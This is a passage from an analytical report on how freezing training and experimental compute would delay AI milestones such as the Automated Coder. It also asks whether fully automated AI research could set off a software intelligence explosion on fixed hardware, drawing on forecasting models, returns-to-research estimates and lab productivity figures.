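The forecasters estimate the distance to the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons to a length that seems sufficient. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, originally chose three-year tasks at 80% reliability. The extrapolation is uncertain because horizons might grow faster than exponentially with effective compute. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the forecasters expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, a purely exponential trend delays the milestone by five years, to 2034.

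The team's previous model, built for its scenario *AI 2027*, treated labour as the only input to software progress, so freezing experimental compute would have had no effect on research. Adding experimental compute as an input pushed back the central forecast for full coding automation by about a year, even with compute still growing.

### Stopping growth in 2027 or 2029

One of the model's developers ran it using Kokotajlo's parameters, with training and experimental compute frozen at two dates. The last column shows the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, which in the model means AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

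| Compute growth | Automated Coder arrives | Wait from the start of the freeze | Then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | Early 2030 | – | 1.33 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | About 12 years instead of 3.2 | Well over 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 2.2 years instead of 1.2 | 4 years |

Delaying the freeze from 2027 to 2029 brings the Automated Coder forward by about eight years. A freeze stops compute from growing, but the lab keeps its existing chips. Two more years of growth at 2× to 3× a year give it four to nine times as much experimental compute as in 2027. The milestone is also closer when the later freeze begins, at 1.2 years away on trend instead of 3.2.

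The slowdown in research also takes time to develop, so if the milestone is close, the lab may reach it before the slowdown matters much.

In the model, waits grow almost fourfold with the early freeze but less than twofold with the late one, so a fixed slowdown factor like those in the gap calculation can't reproduce them. A policymaker who wanted to delay the Automated Coder would gain far more by freezing compute early, and a forecaster who quoted the 2039 date without the date of the freeze would mislead readers.

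The 2039 date would also be later if horizons grew only exponentially. In that case, at the start of 2027 the Automated Coder would be about seven years away at the old rate of progress. At a quarter of that rate, it would take about 28 years and arrive in the mid-2050s.

### Why progress might fall to a quarter

The result for the early freeze matches a rule of thumb from the same discussion. If about half of progress comes directly from larger training runs, and half of the remaining algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, a freeze leaves about a quarter of the progress.

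The model's developer reconstructed this result from survey and interview estimates of how much different resources help research. Ten times more experimental compute would raise research effort by about 2.5×. Compute for experiments has been growing about 3× a year, and in the model that growth slows to 2× by 2030, so it multiplies research effort by between 1.3 and 1.55 each year. A hundred times more coders would only double research effort. The developer raised this to 3× to include other researchers, which means staff growth multiplies research effort by 1.1 to 1.2 each year. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, and about 30% would remain if compute were frozen.

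Algorithmic progress doesn't drop to 30% at once. The developer judged from a chart, which Claude had drawn and which came with a warning that it might be wrong, that it would average about half its old speed over 12 years. The ideas equation gives a way to check this. If research effort was growing at a rate k (in natural logs) and a freeze leaves a fraction m of that growth, average algorithmic progress over T years, relative to the old rate, is

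ln(1 + (e^(mkT) − 1) / m) / (kT)

With the developer's midpoints, research effort grows by 1.4 × 1.15 = 1.61× a year, so k is 0.48. For m = 0.3 and T = 12, the average is 49%, so the chart was about right.

However, the one-quarter figure is an average over a long freeze. Under the same assumptions, total progress immediately falls to half its old speed because training compute stops contributing, then to 38% of the old speed after one year, 23% after five and 17% after 12.

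For the 2027 freeze, this shortcut gives 2040 as the Automated Coder's arrival date, close to the full model's 2039. For the 2029 freeze it gives mid-2032, more than a year later than the full model's date. The shortcut leaves out AI coders, which contribute more by 2029, and this may explain much of the difference. The developer noted that extra coding labour helps less as experimental compute becomes the bottleneck, and guessed that the omissions roughly cancel out for the 2027 freeze.

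The fourfold slowdown assumes that compute supplies half of progress and that research runs at half speed once compute is frozen. If compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, compute supplies 59% of progress, and the slowdown is 4.9-fold with research still at half speed.

The other half, algorithmic progress, is more contentious. Barnett argues that compute caps alone would not slow it dramatically, and if he is right, the overall slowdown could be little more than twofold. Others expect algorithmic progress to stop almost completely, because researchers can't tell which ideas are good until they have the compute to test them. By their account, shortcut connections, which let signals skip layers of a neural network, date back to 1989 but were of little use until hardware improved. This argument is good for a general compute freeze but much weaker for a cap on the largest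 training runs, since most research consists of many smaller runs.

### Catch-up gains in the model

The AI Futures Model doesn't explicitly subtract catch-up gains, but its definition of effective compute excludes most of them, because it tracks the best model of each year and doesn't count newer models that only match older ones with less compute.

Even with this definition, the model could underestimate how much a compute freeze would slow frontier progress. It needs an estimate of how quickly software efficiency has been improving. If that estimate relied on the decline in compute needed to match old capabilities, too much of the frontier's past growth would be attributed to software.

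The shortcut gives a rough size for this error. If software supplied a third of frontier progress before the freeze instead of half, the wait for the Automated Coder from the start of 2027 would be about 24 years instead of 13 or 14, and it would arrive around 2050.

The other projections make different deductions, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| Projection | What stops growing | Deduction for catch-up | Result |
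|---|---|---|---|
| Gap calculation at a quoted 3× | Training compute | Explicit, through the surviving fraction | 3 years become 7.4 to 20.6 |
| One-quarter rule | Training and experimental compute | None | Average speed falls to about a quarter |
| AI Futures Model, 2027 freeze | Training and experimental compute | None, apart from the definition of effective compute | 2039 instead of 2030 |
| AI Futures Model, 2029 freeze | Training and experimental compute | None, apart from the definition of effective compute | March 2031 instead of early 2030 |
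| Whitfill and colleagues | Nothing, but growth slows | None | One-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029 |

### What newer forecasts change

The forecasters have since replaced the baseline used in the frozen-compute runs. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR's revised measurements and new models had shown time horizons growing faster than expected. He also lowered the horizon required for the milestone from three years to one because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

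Kokotajlo's newer median puts the milestone only a year and a half after a freeze at the start of 2027. With that median, the shortcut gives late 2031 instead of 2040. The full model would probably give an even earlier date, because the shortcut overestimated the delay when the milestone was close. Less time remains for an early freeze if forecasters think AI is improving faster.

A later update from the AI Futures Project, for the second quarter of 2026, adds two other ways to set the distance. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. All three methods give similar dates.

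In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2× today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20× at the milestone. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A METR study had measured uplifts of only 1.04× to 1.2×, though METR thinks its figures are too low. Growing from 1.2× to 20× would take 33 months.

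This version doesn't include compute, so it can't project a freeze by itself. Combining the 21 months with the gap calculation at a quoted 3× gives 4.4 years if all algorithmic progress continues, 7 years if half does and 12 years if a quarter does. These figures again apply to a cap on the final training run.

The update also made the full model simulate the training run needed to apply a software improvement. In the earlier version, the improvement raised the best model's capability immediately. The forecasters say the change lets them predict the effects of policies that cut the compute available for AI development. The change also somewhat slows the projected path from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

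The model now also measures capability on Epoch's index. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points, and at the current rate of software research, the score reachable with a fixed amount of compute rises by a constant number of points a year. Forecasting progress with flat compute requires knowing this yearly gain, but outsiders can't observe it directly, and the forecasters themselves now doubt that a single quantity of training compute determines capability. Their headline dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they are not forecasts for a world that limits compute.

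METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification, but the main uncertainties remain. If compute grows at current rates, the simpler model projects that software efficiency will increase between a thousandfold and a hundred-millionfold by 2035. METR names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties. Errors in that measurement matter more in a freeze, because they affect almost the whole forecast rather than only part of it.

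### Do yearly gains compound?

Every projection so far multiplies one year's algorithmic gain by the next. Nesov doubts that the gains multiply this way. He argues that most algorithmic improvements help with the models and tasks of their time and stop mattering a few years later, whereas cheaper computing helps with everything. He compares AI to a farm that grows ten times more apples one year, ten times more oranges the next and ten times more pears the year after, which does not give it a thousand times more fruit.

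An old improvement counts towards a future milestone only if it still works in the best models of that time and helps with the abilities that matter then. Nesov thinks many improvements to training data fail the first condition, because larger models need more data than careful selection leaves. Other improvements, such as training data that raises scores on popular tests without adding much general ability, fail the second. Better pre-training could also lose some of its value if models come to learn most of their important skills through reinforcement learning.

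His evidence includes a comparison from the paper that introduced Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. When researchers trained both on the same data, an updated transformer was about five times as efficient as the 2017 original, which works out to 1.3× a year over six years, far below 3×. He also cites the report on the OLMo 2 models, in which an apparent twofold gain vanished once the researchers reduced the size of the training steps at the end of the run, as developers normally do.

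In the gap calculation, efficiency growth of 1.3× a year would turn the three-year wait into 21 years. Training compute has been growing as much in one year as the transformer's efficiency grew in six. Together, the two have delivered the equivalent of seven years of efficiency gains each year, so freezing compute would slow progress sevenfold. The comparison leaves out mixture-of-experts models, better data and everything after pre-training, so it gives only a lower bound on progress.

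A critic replied that most well-known improvements have kept working at larger scales, including the transformer, the Chinchilla correction and probably reinforcement learning for reasoning. The critic also cited direct comparisons in an appendix to the study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Two of these comparisons gave rates of about 4× a year, although one covered little more than a year. Nesov was not persuaded, because he distrusts the study's indirect comparisons of very different models.

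The critic's examples show that individual gains can last, but a forecast also depends on whether new ones keep arriving. The largest gains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, were one-time events.

Better evidence of repeated gains comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants cut the training time by a factor of about 25 in under two years, or more than 5× a year, without relying on better data. Every record was set on the same task, so the gains clearly compounded. But the contest measures time, which also falls when programmers make better use of the chips, and progress may be slowing. Nesov's objection is also weakest in a case like this, where the model stays small and the task stays fixed.

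Under a compute freeze, as in the contest, training runs would stop growing, so models would not outgrow earlier improvements. That part of Nesov's objection is therefore much weaker, but the part about changing tasks still applies. Suppose the Automated Coder needs three skills, each of which requires a tenfold efficiency gain. If every improvement helps all three skills, researchers need to find only one tenfold gain. If each improvement helps only one skill, they need to find three, which takes three times as long at the same rate of discovery.

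The same correction applies to the past. If earlier gains didn't fully compound, algorithms contributed less to the old trend than the quoted rate implies, so the distance to the milestone is also smaller. A forecaster should treat gains that expire like catch-up gains and remove them from both the future rate of progress and the distance to the milestone. At a quoted rate of 3×, halving the rate for this reason lengthens the projection from 7.4 years to 11.8, whereas correcting only the future rate would give 14.8.

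## Whether automated research could replace compute growth

The long waits in these projections depend on research labour growing slowly, about as fast as labs can hire people. AI systems that do AI research could remove that limit. A lab could run thousands of them on the chips it already has, and if they found better algorithms, the next generation would need less compute or be more capable. Progress might then speed up without any growth in compute, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion.

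### The returns condition

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a lab with fully automated research and fixed hardware. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, but the next doubling is harder to achieve. Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

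Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency. If r is 2, the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as much work as the last one, and a workforce twice as large finishes it in about 30% less time. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much work, so the larger workforce needs twice as long as the last doubling took.

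Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. Eth and Davidson report a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for post-training and new capabilities, Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for constant hardware, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute. They give a 30% to 60% probability of a software intelligence explosion if hardware stops growing once research is fully automated.

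Forethought starts from the same r of 1.4 and ends at 1.2. It raises r to 4 for better capabilities and post-training, then lowers it to 3 because experimental compute is fixed, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer develop algorithms for ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because ideas will be harder to find by 2030. The increases are largely guesses. Without them, the two deductions for fixed compute would by themselves lower r to about 0.6.

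### Simulations with constant compute

Forethought simulates a lab that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the lab 900 times as much research labour, while its compute for training and experiments stays constant. The simulations draw four parameters at random.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
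| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of research speed from doubling the number of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the limits is the most speculative of these. A person learns to do skilled work with the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP. If training the first fully automated researcher took 10²⁸ FLOP, training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Forethought allows for 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for this gap. It adds another 4 to 10 beyond that because the brain learns from too little relevant material and has physical constraints that software does not. The total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is far larger than any efficiency gain on record. In the simulations, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit.

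In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happens within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress does. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so getting three years of overall progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software progress.

These one-year results don't depend much on acceleration. An initial speed-up of 6× that stayed constant for a year would deliver three years of overall progress, and the initial speed-up is above 6× in about 60% of the simulations. Ten years of progress would require a speed-up of 20×, and the initial speed-up is above that in 17% of the simulations. Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. Three years of progress happen within four months in 41% of the simulations, but the initial speed-up would be large enough without acceleration in only 21%.

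The initial speed-up therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as r. The evidence for it is thin. In one survey, five AI researchers gave answers implying a 10× speed-up of software progress when asked about the total, and 28× when asked about each source separately.

### The compute bottleneck

However many researchers a lab has, they need chips to test their ideas. Tom Davidson, in an essay for Forethought, restates this objection with a formula that economists use for production:

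speed = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. As in the AI Futures Model, a negative ρ means labour cannot fully replace compute, so research has a maximum speed. With equal weights, the maximum is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's speed.

| ρ | Maximum speed with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.4 | 6× |
| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.15 | 102× |
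| −0.1 | 1,024× |
| 0 | No maximum |

The objection has four premises. The first is that the formula describes AI research. The second is that estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. The third is that AI research resembles the rest of the economy, which would limit its speed to about 2 to 100 times today's. The fourth is that ideas get harder to find, so research could not sustain even that speed on fixed compute.

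Davidson doubts that the formula holds for automated research. Economists have typically fitted it to data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but automation would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. The formula also makes the scarcest input limit overall progress, whereas AI research might have several routes to progress, some of which need few large experiments, and only one has to work.

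He also thinks the economic estimates of ρ are too low. Most measure what happens within a year or so, before firms have reorganised production around the more plentiful input. ρ seems closer to zero over longer periods, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in weeks.

On the third premise, he points out that the economic data cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times faster if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. More efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments with the same compute.

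A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest runs count, and that the number of these would stay fixed if compute stopped growing. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is weak evidence about a freeze, because the largest runs were growing during that decade and some of the measured progress depended on that growth. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

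Davidson considers a maximum below 10× implausible and one below 30× doubtful, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is an untested judgment about what unlimited research talent could do with today's chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure substitution at AI labs, but their results were inconclusive.

The last premise can matter as much as the maximum speed. Suppose efficiency is growing 3× a year when automation immediately makes research six times faster, and more labour then adds nothing. The time needed for a hundredfold efficiency gain depends on the exponent in the ideas equation that measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Forethought's median corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5 for training efficiency, which gives 2.7 years. The pessimistic value of 1.05 used for the earlier freeze calculations gives 18 years. Steady growth of 3× a year would take 4.2 years, so even with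 a sixfold speed-up, the gain could arrive either sooner or much later than on the old trend.

Training time could also slow the feedback loop, because each new generation of AI has to be trained before it can do research. Eth and Davidson expect a lab to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run took two months and each later run took 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Accounting for retraining time hardly changes Forethought's results.

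Davidson's final estimate is a 10% to 40% chance of at least five orders of magnitude of progress within a year on fixed hardware. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, puts the chance of a similar outcome at about 15%.

### How strong is the loop in 2026?

The simulations begin after full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the feedback is now. They hold compute fixed and multiply three quantities:

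1. The return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs. They assume that both grow about 3× a year, so the return is 1.
2. The extra research effort that a lab gets from one more point on Epoch's capabilities index.
3. The index points gained from more efficient algorithms, about 6.5 for each natural-log unit, or 15 for a tenfold improvement.

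If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in compute or staff. For that to happen, one more index point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually increases productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when coding tools had no clear effect on productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is equivalent to a 9% increase per point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

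The comparison is rough. They think the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4× to 2×, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. An average over 16 points also hides recent changes. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the rate would be 19% per point, above the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

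The labs' figures are rising quickly, but all are self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. *RSI Is the New AGI* says that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models.

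OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

These figures are good evidence that labs find AI useful in research, but much weaker evidence about the pace of discovery. Lines of code and spending are inputs to research, and a lab can produce eight times as much code while still waiting for the same experiments to finish.

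METR has tested more directly whether AI models can make discoveries, using the NanoGPT speedrun. The Decoder reports that six models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, tried to improve a record from March 2026 and made only small contributions. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% of speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues note that the agents found cheap improvements at first but gained little after the first few thousand dollars.

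Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging apples. If this is generally true, adding more copies of today's AI is a poor substitute for adding human researchers. However, better models may find harder improvements, and the agents started from the contest's 78th record, after earlier contributors had probably found the easiest gains.

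### Which rate of progress belongs in the condition

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can reverse the conclusion. Epoch AI notes that some analyses of an intelligence explosion assumed progress of 3× a year, while its own best guess is 10×. On a log scale, 10× is 2.1 times as fast as 3×, so the estimated return to research would roughly double. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7% per index point. Their 9% estimate would then be above the threshold, which would mean that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun.

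But that conclusion is wrong if much of the 10× is catch-up, because the calculation converts all of it into higher capability. If a tenfold improvement is worth 15 points on the index, progress of 10× a year would by itself add 15 points a year, yet the frontier has gained about 14 points a year from all sources, including larger training runs. So either the 10× includes gains that never reached the frontier, or a tenfold improvement is worth fewer than 15 points.

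A forecaster does not have to choose a rate for this calculation, because the product of the first and third quantities equals the index points that better methods add to the frontier each year, divided by the growth of research inputs. If training compute grew 5× a year, better methods supplied perhaps 3.4 to 8.5 of the 14 points, and the threshold is between 13% and roughly a third. If training compute hardly grew and methods supplied all 14 points, the threshold is 8%, slightly below the estimated 9%. The strength of the loop therefore depends on how much the frontier gains at fixed compute, which is also the unknown in the earlier projections.

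Catch-up gains still affect the amount of research labour. If distillation cut the cost of running an automated researcher to a fifth, the lab could run five times as many copies. Using Forethought's median value for how much extra researchers speed up research, it would go about 1.6 times as fast, though the lab would get this gain only once.

Scale dependence makes an explosion look less likely. Epoch AI notes that existing models of the explosion treat gains that came partly from larger training runs as gains from research, so they overstate what more research could achieve on fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do not raise capability until T grows, so automating research does not help.

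They also offer a more optimistic explanation, that researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. Under a long freeze, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work better at the existing scale, as academic labs already do to some extent. Better data may also allow progress under the limit, since AI systems could build better practice problems without larger training runs. After weighing both corrections, Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before, but still possible.

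### Freezing compute before or after automation

In Eth and Davidson's analysis and Forethought's main simulations, hardware growth stops only once research is fully automated. In a variant where automation arrives gradually, compute grows 4,096-fold over five years before it stops. These results therefore don't cover the case where compute growth stops today.

A lab whose compute stops growing before full automation has to get there with its human researchers and whatever help existing AI can give. Forethought's illustrative figure for training the first automated researcher, 10²⁸ FLOP, is 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the final run stayed at Grok 4's size, methods would have to become 20 times more efficient, which would take 2.7 years at 3× a year. If experimental compute also stopped growing and the lab hired nobody, the same gain would take about 19 years under the pessimistic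 version of the ideas equation. Existing AI tools would shorten both waits by an unknown amount. In the AI Futures Model, a freeze in 2027 likewise causes a far longer delay than one in 2029.

After automation, a compute freeze might have little effect for a year or more, even if r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and software efficiency doubles every month at first. Progress then slows, but the first year still yields roughly as much improvement as a year does today. If r is 0.9 and efficiency doubles every three days at first, the first year yields roughly five years of progress at today's rate, the second year 1.5 years and the third year one year.

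The growth in research effort also depends on which compute is frozen. If a regulator capped only the final training run, the lab could keep buying chips for automated researchers and their experiments, so Forethought's fixed-compute simulations would underestimate that growth. If the world's chip stock were frozen, labs would have to split the existing chips between running automated researchers and testing their ideas.
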